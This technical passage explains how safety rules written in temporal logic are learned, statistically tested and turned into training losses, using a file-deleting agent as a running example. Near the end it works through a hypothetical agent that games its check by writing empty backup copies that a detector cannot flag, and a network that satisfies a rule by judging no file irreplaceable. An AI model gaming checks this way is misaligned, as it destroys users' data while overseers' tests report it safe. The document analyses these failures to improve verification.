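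The safety formula `G ¬q`, "never reach q", fails in the same two environments. The right button never leads to q, while repeatedly pressing the wrong one eventually does with probability 1. With $p = 0.0001$, a robot that keeps pressing the wrong button takes 10,000 presses on average to reach q, so it may look safe for a long time even though its policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.

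To extend the argument to every other LTL formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues prove that each has a loop that gives the formula one truth value if a run repeats it forever. After any finite number of repetitions, however, a run can still leave the loop in a way that gives the formula the opposite value. For the ban on unsafe deletions, the loop is "delete nothing", and a run leaves it by deleting the thesis. They then build the two environments around this loop, so that learning the formula would require telling the two buttons apart.

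### How much the theorem rules out

The result concerns the worst case when the designer knows only the environment's size, and doesn't show that learners usually fail on temporal formulas. When Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on the button environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms found good policies given enough samples. The number of samples they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell, as the theorem predicts, so a user who doesn't know $p$ can't tell when to stop.

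Nor does the theorem show that a learner with a discounted reward would understand the buttons any better. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching h, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.0001$. Always pressing the right button is then worth

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \approx 0.0098$$

and always pressing the wrong one is worth 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, both policies count as nearly optimal. The discounted learner can keep its promise without ever finding out which button is which, because the promise is weaker. That may be perfectly acceptable to an owner who has no use for a robot that arrives after 10,000 steps, but it's no help to an owner who wants it never to reach q.

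Quantifiers over a fixed list of files don't affect whether a guarantee is possible, because they only abbreviate longer propositional formulas. "No unsaved file is deleted in the next 30 steps" is finitary however many files are on the list. But a guarantee usually requires more samples as files are added, because PAC bounds usually grow with the number of states, and each file multiplies that number by four in the disk example.

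### Deadlines and known probabilities

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to add a deadline. "Reach h within 1,000 steps" is finitary, so one fixed number of samples is enough whatever the value of $p$. If $p$ is 0.0001, the best policy meets the deadline 9.5% of the time, and the learner must find the right button to come close to that. If $p$ is a million times smaller, even the best policy almost never meets the deadline, so the learner may choose either button. Deadlines can make LTL formulas unwieldy, since "a holds for 100 steps" needs 100 terms, but researchers have designed more compact languages for such tasks.

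A designer who wants to keep the infinite horizon can give the learner a lower limit on the probability of any possible outcome. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, then 299 trials of that action have at least a 95% chance of producing a given possible outcome at least once, because $0.99^{299} < 0.05$. If the outcome hasn't appeared by then, the learner can treat it as impossible. To keep the total risk of a mistake at 5% over 1,000 such outcomes, the learner needs 986 trials of each action instead of 299. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a PAC guarantee for LTL under this assumption.

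For a dice game, the designer can work out this limit from the rules. For a tape drive that might fail once in a million copies, the limit has to be one in a million, and ruling out a failure takes about three million trials. If the true probability is even lower, the guarantee no longer applies. Other algorithms need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, the same kind of knowledge that a shield's model contains. In the button environments, that knowledge would be enough to resolve the learner's uncertainty immediately.

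Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, ask the designer for a length of time instead. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For a fixed policy, the ε-recurrence time is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length $T$ visits every state of such a set twice. By then, one can usually tell how the run will behave forever. The recurrence time of an MDP is the longest recurrence time of any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. With ε = 0.05, it is about 300 steps in the button environments if $p = 0.01$, and about 30,000 if $p = 0.0001$.

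Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes $T$ as input and works on the product of the MDP with the formula's automaton. It calls an action in a state "known" once the agent has tried it there $k$ times. For known actions it uses the observed frequencies, and it assumes that every other action leads straight to success, which encourages the agent to try those actions. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for $T$ steps, updates the counts and repeats. It stops when every action that the policy could take within $T$ steps is known.

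Perez and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that is polynomial in $T$ and the other inputs. For a designer who knows only the smallest transition probability, they also derive an upper limit on $T$:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}$$

This bound can be extremely loose. With three states, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and ε = 0.05, it gives about 22 million steps for the button environments, where the true value is about 300. So the method is attractive mainly when someone can estimate the recurrence time directly, for example from experience with similar machines.

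Yang and colleagues mention a more modest option, in which the algorithm returns a policy along with the smallest ε it can guarantee. In a hard environment this ε may be 1, which is no guarantee at all, but the user at least knows that the policy comes without one.

### Changing the objective

A designer can also replace the formula with a continuous objective that resembles it. Yang and colleagues prove that discounted reward machines are PAC-learnable, using the same calculation that gave 917 steps. A version of LTL in which each operator expires after a random time is also PAC-learnable.

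They also examine a method by Bozkurt and colleagues that translates a formula into an automaton with two discount factors. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of $1-\gamma_1$ and discounts the future by $\gamma_1$, while every other state gives no reward and discounts by $\gamma_2$. As both factors approach 1 in the right way, the best policy for this reward becomes the best policy for the formula. For any fixed pair of factors, the objective is PAC-learnable. Some factors below 1 are close enough to give the right policy, but which ones depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The user therefore gets a guarantee for the discounted reward, but can't be sure that the best policy for that reward is also best for the formula. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* likewise criticizes existing LTL learners with proofs of optimality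 because it is unclear how to choose their key settings in practice and they need a great many samples.

Averaging the reward over the whole run avoids discounting. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show that averaging a Markovian reward isn't enough, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't change the average, so a car that never visits gets the same average reward as one that visits once.

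They then prove that a reward machine can do it. The machine records the state of the formula's automaton and every transition the agent has seen so far. It uses this record to identify loops where the agent could apparently stay forever and satisfy the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows such a loop. If the agent leaves the loop, it gives no reward until the agent discovers a new transition. A loop may have an exit that the agent hasn't seen yet, but an agent that stays in the loop will almost certainly find it eventually, and the machine then revises its list. The policy with the highest average reward is therefore also the best policy for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are.

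The memory needed grows exponentially, doubling with every transition that might exist. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

Neither average-reward nor LTL objectives are PAC-learnable, so Le and colleagues aim only for convergence in the limit. In round $k$, their algorithm solves a discounted version of the problem with discount factor $1 - 1/k$, tolerance $1/k$ and failure probability $1/k^2$. With probability 1, every policy it produces from some round onwards is optimal, but the proof gives no way to tell when the algorithm has reached that round.

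### Guessing the missing probability

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get the same kind of result without translating the formula into a reward. Their algorithm handles formulas of the form "eventually reach the target". Combining the MDP with the formula's automaton reduces other LTL formulas to this form, where the target is the set of states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1.

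The algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability and keeps lowering the guess. It works in stages $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, each with these steps:

1. Set the guess $p_k$, the tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ and the failure probability $\delta_k$ all to $1/2^k$.
2. Simulate $N_k$ runs from the start. At each step, take a random action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise take the best action according to the previous stage. Stop a run when it reaches the target or appears to be trapped in a set of states with no exit. To count as a trap, a set must show no exit after at least $\ln \delta_C / \ln(1-p_k)$ trials of each action that stays inside it, where $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk of being wrong.
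3. Estimate each transition probability cautiously, by subtracting a margin from its observed frequency. After $n$ trials the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_P)/(2n)}$, where $\delta_P$ is the accepted risk that the estimate is off by more than this.
4. Merge each set of states in which the agent could circle forever into a single state.
5. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the best chance of reaching the target from each state, by repeatedly updating both bounds from those of the states that follow.
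6. Output the policy that takes the action with the highest upper bound in each state. In a merged set, the agent heads for the best exit.

Suppose an action led to the target in 600 of 1,000 trials and to a trap in the other 400. With $\delta_P = 0.05$ the margin is about 0.043, so the cautious estimates are 0.557 for the target and 0.357 for the trap, which leaves a probability of 0.086 unassigned. Counting that remainder as failure gives a lower bound of 0.557 on the chance of reaching the target, and counting it as success gives an upper bound of 0.643.

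Merging is necessary because of loops. If two states lead only to each other and neither is a target, the true chance of reaching a target is 0, but their upper bounds start at 1 and stay there because each is computed from the other.

The argument that the algorithm eventually succeeds starts with the guess $p_k$, which must at some point fall below the true smallest probability. If that probability is 0.01, this happens at stage 7, where the guess is 1/128. From then on, with enough simulations, each stage $k$ has an ordinary PAC guarantee that its policy is within $1/2^k$ of optimal with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$.

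Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best score and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy of this kind must be exactly optimal. If the gap is 0.001, the tolerance falls below it at stage 10.

Finally, the failure probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the algorithm fails only finitely often with probability 1. From stage 10 onwards, the probabilities add up to $1/512$, so the chance that any of those stages returns a worse policy is at most 0.2%.

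The algorithm can't announce that it has reached this point, because whether it has depends on the smallest probability and the gap, and it has access to neither. No other algorithm could always do so either. In a third room, neither button ever does anything. An algorithm that always stops with an announcement must also do so here, usually within some number of presses $N$. If $p$ is so small that $N$ presses will almost certainly have no effect, the algorithm makes its announcement in R and B too, and in at least one of them it is wrong about half the time.

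Le and colleagues prove that every policy is optimal from some round onwards. Palasamudram and colleagues prove the same, though they describe their guarantee as stronger. Their advance is that their thresholds depend on properties of the MDP itself, and that they provide an implementation.

The theoretical thresholds can take many stages to reach. If all the probabilities are multiples of 1/100, the paper's general lower bound on the gap for three states and two actions is about $4 \times 10^{-30}$, and the tolerance does not become that small until stage 98. The proof's estimate of how often a run shows the rarest transition is just as pessimistic, at one run in 17 billion for stage 7 with μ = 0.1.

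In practice the algorithm did much better. The researchers tested a version with some practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policy's success rate typically settled at stage 2. On a benchmark about processes that compete for shared resources, the bounds started to tighten only at around stage 16, so the algorithm had found a good policy long before the bounds could show that it was good. Not every benchmark was demanding, since on one of them even the best policy has no chance of reaching the target. The method builds an explicit model of the environment, and extending it to learners that don't is future work.

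### Deep learning without a guarantee

For robots with cameras and continuous positions, researchers usually train neural networks and measure how well the networks perform. Brozovich and colleagues developed one such method for cases where the automaton for a long formula is too large to build, or where a task has no finite automaton.

The system has two networks. The predictor reads the whole history of a run and estimates the probability that the agent will still satisfy the specification. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which take the place of the automaton's state. After each batch of runs, the predictor learns from whether the runs succeeded. The actor learns by comparing the runs' rewards, with exponentially more weight on high rewards because successes are rare at first.

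Brozovich and colleagues prove that some policy using the features in place of the automaton is optimal if the predictor's error is at most ε and any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε in their chances of success from the same position. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find that policy or how many runs it would take.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to visit two landmarks repeatedly, go to a third whenever it passed a fourth, and avoid both a forbidden area and another robot. Over five training runs, the method's average reward was 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that were given the automaton. It learned more slowly than either because it had to work out the task's structure from successes and failures alone. A simple classifier identified the automaton's true state from the predictor's internal state with 99.6%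 accuracy, which suggests that the predictor had learned a substitute for the automaton.

In the other test, an agent on a grid had to do one errand $n$ times, then another errand exactly $n$ times, with $n$ as large as possible. No finite automaton can describe this task. The best rival method averaged $n = 2$. The new method reached $n = 9$ in four of its five training runs, but never got beyond $n = 1$ in the fifth. Its average reward was 7.4 when the predictor was Mamba, a network designed for long sequences, but 0.17 when the predictor was a transformer.

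Both tests used episodes of fixed length, 400 steps on the grid and 675 for the robot, so the theorem about LTL doesn't rule out a guarantee for either. The PAC results above don't cover the robot, because they assume a finite number of states and its positions are continuous. With this method, a designer can find out whether training has produced a good policy or a poor one only by testing the finished policy.

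## Putting a quantified formula into a statistical safety test

Suppose the disk owner has a trained agent and wants to test it before it touches real files. The rule is still

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall f\,(\textit{deleting}(f) \rightarrow \textit{backed\_up}(f))$$

A Seldonian safety test returns a policy only if held-out data show that a measured quantity stays within a limit. To use a quantified formula in such a test, the owner has to turn it into a quantity they can estimate from data.

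According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, users write constraints with arithmetic, `min`, `max`, `abs`, `exp` and named statistics such as a false positive rate, so a constraint cannot contain quantifiers or temporal operators. For agents, the available statistics include `J_pi_new`, the expected return of the new policy. The owner can have the program that scores each run check the formula and give a reward of 1 at the end of the run if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. `J_pi_new` is then the probability of satisfying the formula, and the owner can write the constraint `J_pi_new >= 0.997`.

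### "Never" becomes "rarely"

The owner runs the agent on copies of the disk for 1,000 independent episodes of 30 simulated days each, and no episode breaks the rule. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% at $p \approx 0.003$. The record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.3%. For $n$ clean episodes and an accepted risk δ of being wrong, the bound is

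$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With δ = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so the chess robot needed about 3 million accident-free games for a bound of one in a million. One violation among the 1,000 would raise the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%.

The formula contains "always", but the test covers only 30 days. If each month is like a fresh episode, a 0.3% chance of a violation per month becomes 3.5% over a year and 30% over ten years. Longer episodes would narrow this gap, but no finite number of them can establish what happens on an endless run, for the reasons in the previous section.

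A shield is the better tool for the disk rule, since the agent can check for backups. The statistical test is more useful for rules that nobody can check in time, but the disk rule is easier to calculate with.

### A hundred files

Suppose the disk holds 100 files. The owner could test each ground instance separately, using the same 1,000 episodes for every file. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. For all 100 conclusions to hold together with 95% confidence, each may therefore be wrong with probability at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A clean record then gives each file a bound of

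$$1 - 0.0005^{1/1000} \approx 0.76\%$$

The owner wants to know the chance that the agent loses at least one file. Adding up the 100 bounds gives a bound of 76%, which is nearly useless.

Scoring the whole conjunction as one event gives 0.3% from the same episodes. The separate tests give a higher figure because they don't account for each clean episode being clean for every file at once, so they have to allow for the agent losing each file in a different 0.76% of episodes. It is therefore better to evaluate "for all" inside the episode and apply the statistics only to the final 0 or 1. Separate tests are still useful if the owner wants a stricter limit for the thesis than for the logs.

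Files in the same episode can be lost together, so 100 files in 1,000 episodes should not be counted as 100,000 independent trials. Counting them that way would give a bound of 0.003%. But if a bug wipes the whole disk in 0.2% of episodes, there is a 13.5% chance that 1,000 episodes are all clean. The owner would then report, with supposed 95% confidence, a bound almost 70 times too low.

An episode in which the agent deletes nothing trivially satisfies the if-then rule. If the agent deleted files in only 50 of the 1,000 episodes, all without a violation, the bound on the violation rate among episodes with deletions is 5.8%. The 0.3% bound is still correct for the mix of episodes in the test, but it would mislead an owner whose real disk is always nearly full.

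### Kinds of file absent from the data

In the formula, "for all f" covers every file the agent will ever meet, but the test covers only the files that appeared in the episodes. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) notes that the same problem arises in training. If a program samples objects instead of going through all of them, its evaluation of the quantifier is no longer sound, because different samples give different truth values.

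Suppose encrypted archives turn up in one episode in 10,000, and the agent always deletes them without saving them. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test episodes contain no archive. If they don't, the agent passes, and the test's bound on the violation rate is correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. But the bound only limits how often the agent breaks the rule and doesn't identify which files are safe. If the owner later starts encrypting everything, the agent will break the rule constantly. Testing files one by one wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the test episodes contained no archives.

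The owner could stage another 1,000 episodes that each contain an archive. If no violations occurred, the bound for such episodes would be 0.3%. This test requires someone to think of archives in advance.

### "There exists" and formulas about rates

Using "there exists" within an episode does not complicate the test. The requirement that every file has a copy somewhere at the end of the episode, $\forall f\,\exists g\;\textit{copy\_of}(g,f)$, is either true or false for each episode, and a program can check which. A thousand episodes without a violation again give a bound of 0.3%.

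A formula's probability is harder to estimate when the data cover its parts only separately. Suppose two tape drives each try to copy a file every night, and the owner knows only that each succeeds on 88% to 92% of nights. At least one copy could exist on as few as 88% of nights if the drives always fail together, or on every night if they never do. The owner can therefore conclude only that "there exists a copy" is true on between 88% and 100% of nights.

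Putting "for all" in front makes the guarantee much weaker. Each of the 100 files may lack a copy on 12% of nights, and if those nights differ between files, they could cover every night. The guaranteed share of nights on which all the files have copies is therefore zero. Even if each file had a copy on 99.9% of nights, the guaranteed share for all 100 would be only 90%.

An owner who is willing to assume that the drives fail independently can write the chance of at least one copy as an equation in their success rates $a$ and $b$. The Seldonian software then passes the intervals for $a$ and $b$ through the equation step by step. The answer depends on how the owner writes it:

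| Equation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0.986 to 0.994 |
| $a+b-ab$ | 0.914 to 1.066 |

The two expressions are always equal, but $a$ and $b$ each appear twice in the second, and the interval calculation lets $a$ be 0.88 in one place and 0.92 in the other. Expanding nested quantifiers tends to repeat the same quantities many times, so the intervals can soon become too wide to use.

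Quantifiers can also range over the rates themselves. "Every drive fails at most 1% of the time" limits the `max` of the failure rates, and "some drive fails at most 1% of the time" limits their `min`. UMass Amherst's method requires the intervals for all the quantities to hold at once, so it divides δ among them. The "some drive" claim requires this division because the more bad drives there are, the likelier it is that one passes by luck. With ten drives, testing each at 0.5% instead of 5% keeps that chance at or below 5%, but raises the number of clean copies a drive needs to pass from 299 to 528. The "every drive" claim doesn't require division, because a false claim is accepted only if a bad drive passes its own test, which already has a probability of at most 5%.

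### Testing a new policy on old records

So far the owner has run the new policy itself. If that is too risky or too slow, there may still be records of an older policy at work. Estimating from them how the new policy would behave is called off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling works as it did for single decisions, except that each run's weight is now a product with one factor per decision:

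$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) [\text{run } i \text{ violates the formula}]$$

Here β is the old policy, π is the new one, and $T$ is the number of decisions in a run.

Suppose each decision has the same probabilities as in the earlier loan example, so each step multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is $0.5 \times 1.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 1.36$ after one step and $1.36^T$ after $T$ steps. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted runs are as informative as $n/1.36^T$ direct runs.

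| Decisions per run | Average squared weight | What 1,000 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 735 runs |
| 10 | 22 | 46 runs |
| 20 | 469 | 2 runs |
| 50 | 4.8 million | less than one run |

Temporal formulas make long products of weights hard to avoid, because a formula's truth can depend on the whole run. The ban on unsafe deletions is a partial exception. No later step can undo a violation, so the estimate can leave out the weights of all steps after it. By contrast, a failure of "every file is eventually backed up" is certain only at the end of the episode.

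A record without violations is also much weaker evidence of safety here. If none of the old runs contains a violation, the estimate is 0 for every new policy, including one that deletes the thesis as soon as it finds it. A valid bound has to allow for the large weights that rare runs could have carried. With 20 decisions, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 470 to the estimate, although the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

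Another approach uses the records to estimate the surroundings instead of the policy. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) bounds each transition probability of an MDP, then calculates the range of success probabilities consistent with those bounds. Because the bounds apply to the surroundings, they remain valid whichever policy the owner evaluates, and there are no weights to multiply. But the method needs a finite MDP whose possible transitions are known, and, as with a shield, the number of states grows rapidly as files are added.

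### Looking at the results more than once

Running more episodes whenever the agent fails the test breaks the statistical guarantee. If a 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong after 100 episodes and another 5% chance after 200, the chance that at least one of them is wrong can exceed 5%. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of interval and some true probabilities, an interval will eventually miss the true value with probability 1 if one keeps checking forever. This happens because the intervals shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of episodes, while the random error of an average eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that.

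This mistake is common in published work. According to Kueffner and colleagues, it invalidates the correctness proofs of several algorithms, including ω-PAC, the method from the previous section that requires the designer to supply a recurrence time. The problem is how these algorithms reuse their confidence, so they can be corrected, but only with different intervals.

One correction is to divide δ among the planned checks. For example, check number $i$ can use $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, because these amounts add up to at most δ however many checks there are. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the owner can check after every episode and stop at any time.

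Some confidence sequences work like a bet. To test the claim that the violation rate is $q$, one starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each episode at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the chance that the stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. When the stake does grow 20-fold, one can therefore reject $q$, and the interval consists of all the rates that one hasn't yet rejected. In one of the methods that Kueffner and colleagues tested, the stake after $t$ clean episodes is

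$$\frac{1}{(t+1)(1-q)^t}$$

After 1,000 clean episodes this rules out rates above 0.99%, a bound about three times looser than that of a single planned test. For a bound of 0.3%, the costs compare as follows:

| How the owner checks | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Once, after a number fixed in advance | about 1,000 |
| At the tenth check, with δ divided as above | about 2,700 |
| At the tenth check, with δ halved each time | about 3,300 |
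| After every episode | about 3,700 |

So being able to check the results at any time requires less than four times as many episodes, which seems reasonable. On standard benchmarks, the new methods needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. Part of that gain came from updating the calculation after every sample and using it to decide where to sample next.

Such a sequence of episode scores covers one fixed policy, so a retrained agent needs new test episodes. UMass Amherst lists the safe reuse of test data as an open problem and mentions confidence sequences as a possible solution. Bounds on the environment, where available, avoid this problem because they cover all policies.

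### Turning the formula into a training signal

A test can only accept or reject. The designer also needs a way to find a policy that is likely to pass, and a score of 0 or 1 doesn't show a neural network which small change would help. Differentiable logics translate a formula into arithmetic, so that a small change in the network's outputs produces a small change in the score. Training can then use the score like any other loss, the quantity that a network learns to make small. These translations come in several versions:

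| Part of the formula | DL2 (a loss, 0 is true) | Product logic (a degree of truth, 1 is true) |
|---|---|---|
| $x \le y$ | $\max(x-y,\,0)$ | no fixed rule |
| $A$ and $B$ | $A + B$ | $A \cdot B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $A \cdot B$ | $A + B - A \cdot B$ |
| if $A$ then $B$ | translate "not $A$, or $B$" | $1 - A + A \cdot B$ |
| for all | add over the list | multiply over the list |

The rules for DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) are from *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023). Van Krieken and colleagues analyse the rules for product logic and many alternatives. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues express DL2 and competing logics in one first-order language.

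Suppose a network gives each file a score $a$ for deleting it and a score $c$ for having backed it up first. For DL2, a file counts as deleted if $a > 0.5$ and as backed up if $c \geq 0.5$.

| File | $a$ | $c$ | Product logic | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Log | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Video | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All files | | | 0.25 | 0.12 |

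In both versions, the thesis accounts for most of the problem, and training would push its scores towards "don't delete" or "back up first".

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses a full first-order language in which neural networks compute the predicates. A variable stands for a finite list of examples, and a quantifier can have a guard that restricts it, such as "for all files larger than a gigabyte". The paper evaluates quantifiers with forms of averaging. An average is less affected by exceptions than a product, but it can hide the one case that matters. If 99 of 100 files are safe and the agent is certain to delete the other one while it is unsaved, the plain average is 0.99 and the product is 0.

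*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula is true. In the table above, that is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$, which equals minus the logarithm of the product score because no quantity appears twice. The two differ when a quantity is repeated. If $A$ has the value 0.9, product logic gives "$A$ and $A$" the value 0.81, while semantic loss still uses 0.9. Logically equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss. However, the loss can take a lot of computation, and it works only for propositional formulas, so the designer has to expand "for all" into its ground instances.

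According to a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas, discussed in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), no operation on two numbers has all three properties one would want from "and". Repeating a condition shouldn't change the score, the grouping of conditions shouldn't matter, and improving any one condition should always improve the score. DL2's sum lacks the first property, a version of "and" developed for signal temporal logic lacks the second, and taking the minimum lacks the third.

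### Satisfying the formula in the wrong way

When these translations work, they make sensible corrections. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network gives fairly high scores to one object in a picture being a chair and to a second object being part of it, but a middling score to the second being a cushion. Given the rule that parts of chairs are cushions or armrests, the strongest correction raises the score for "cushion", which matches what a person would conclude.

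But an implication is also true whenever its premise is false. In product logic, the score of "if deleting, then backed up" rises at the rate $a$ as $c$ increases, and at the rate $1-c$ as $a$ decreases. For the video, these rates are 0.1 and 0.5. On a disk with many files that the agent is already unlikely to delete, the incentive is therefore mostly to make deletion even less likely.

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this implication bias. They trained a small network on coloured shapes, with labels for the shapes only and a single rule linking "blue" and "circle". The network classified the colours correctly at first but ended up never predicting blue. In one version it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them. They address this by ignoring or reducing the contribution of examples whose loss is already low, since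 most of these are unrelated to the rule.

Making the premise of a prohibition false is often harmless. An agent that doesn't delete the thesis has obeyed the rule, and the reward for freeing space still gives it a reason to delete some files. The danger is greater when the network also computes the premise. Given "if a file is irreplaceable, don't delete it", a network can reduce its loss by judging that no file is irreplaceable. It would then pass a safety test that relied on the same judgement.

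Semantic loss has a similar weakness. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a classifier of handwritten digits had to satisfy a rule that certain images were not a 9. It did so 100% of the time by spreading its probability over the other nine digits, without identifying the right one.

How "for all" is computed can also stall learning. If the score is the minimum over all files, only the worst file provides a signal. Another standard choice, the Łukasiewicz method, adds up how far each of the $n$ instances falls short of full truth and gives no signal once the total reaches 1. Van Krieken and colleagues show that it provides a signal for only $1/n!$ of possible inputs, or one in 3.6 million for ten files. The combinations that worked best in their experiments did not obey the usual laws of logic.

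### From a low loss to a certified result

Even zero loss on the training data doesn't guarantee how a network will behave on other inputs. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured this gap by training image classifiers with a formula and then giving the same formula to a verifier. Each formula made a claim about all images within a small distance of a given image. They first searched for a counterexample near each test image. The verifier then had 30 seconds per case to try to prove that none existed.

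| Rule | Logic used in training | Search found no counterexample | Verifier proved the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confuse clothing with footwear | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% |
| Never confuse clothing with footwear | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% |
| Keep the same digit | Minimum | 94.7% | 0% |
| Keep the same digit | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% |

In the third row, the verifier left only 0.4% of cases undecided, so it found counterexamples for nearly all the images that the search had cleared. The search uses the same arithmetic as the training. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the signal disappears once the formula is satisfied, which makes nearby violations hard to find.

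QLL, the paper's own logic, keeps a signal in that case. It scores violations as positive and satisfied conditions as negative, and combines two scores with a smooth version of their maximum:

$$\frac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\right)$$

With $p = 5$, two conditions that each hold by a margin of 0.1 get a combined score of about +0.04, which counts as a violation. Training therefore aims for a wider margin than the original formula requires. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the loss to the truth of the formula, and describe their experiments as demonstrations on small models. Results also varied a lot between training runs. The 46% figure had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

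Certified training connects the two stages more closely by putting the verifier's bounds into the loss. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a model for controlling a quadrotor drone was five times faster to verify after certified training than after training on counterexamples.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) comes closest to combining differentiable training with a statistical test. It trains a controller together with a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the controller will probably reach its goal safely. The first stage can use an ordinary loss on sampled constraints. The second solves an optimisation problem in which the constraints must hold exactly at a finite number of randomly chosen states. This gives a PAC guarantee that the constraints fail on at most a very small set of states. But the promised probability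 of reaching the goal safely follows only if the constraints hold on that small set too, so the "for all states" claim still depends on unsampled states.

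## Whether the predicates and the formula capture what people mean

A policy can pass every test in the previous section and still delete the only copy of the thesis. Suppose the agent writes an empty file named `thesis` to the tape, the labelling function marks the thesis as backed up, and the agent deletes the original. The formula is right, but the predicate is wrong, because `backed_up(thesis)` counts as true when it is false. It is also possible for every predicate to be right and the formula to mean something its author didn't intend. An error in the formula, such as a wrong quantifier, remains even if the labelling function is improved, and rereading the formula won't show that the backup file is empty.

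### Detectors that miss violations

A few lines of code can evaluate a predicate that depends only on a directory listing. But a robot has to recognise a hand in a camera image, and a monitor for an office assistant may have to judge whether an email contains private information. A neural network trained on labelled examples usually supplies the truth values of such predicates, and it makes mistakes.

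Suppose the owner uses a detector like this to look for violations in the 1,000 test episodes, and it misses 20% of them at random. It flags nothing. With 95% confidence, the rate of flagged violations is then at most 0.3%. Since the detector flags only 80% of violations, the true rate is at most 0.3%/0.8, or about 0.37%. For a miss rate $m$, the bound is $0.3\%/(1-m)$:

| Share of violations missed | Bound on the true violation rate |
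|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.37% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | none |

Random misses are therefore easy to correct for. But $m$ has to be the miss rate for the policy under test, and the owner probably measured it on older runs. Suppose the detector only checks whether the file's name appears on the tape. It catches every deletion of a file that has no copy and misses every deletion of a file whose copy is empty. In the old runs, a faulty drive produced empty copies in one violation out of five, so the measured miss rate was 20%.

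Now the owner trains an agent with a reward of 10 for freeing the space and a penalty $w$ for each violation that the detector flags. Copying the thesis properly takes six steps, and writing an empty file takes one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proper copy returns $10 \times 0.9^6 \approx 5.3$ and the empty copy returns $10 \times 0.9 = 9$. No value of $w$ changes this, because the detector never flags an empty copy. The agent learns to make only empty copies, so $m$ rises to 1 and the 1,000 clean episodes provide no evidence.

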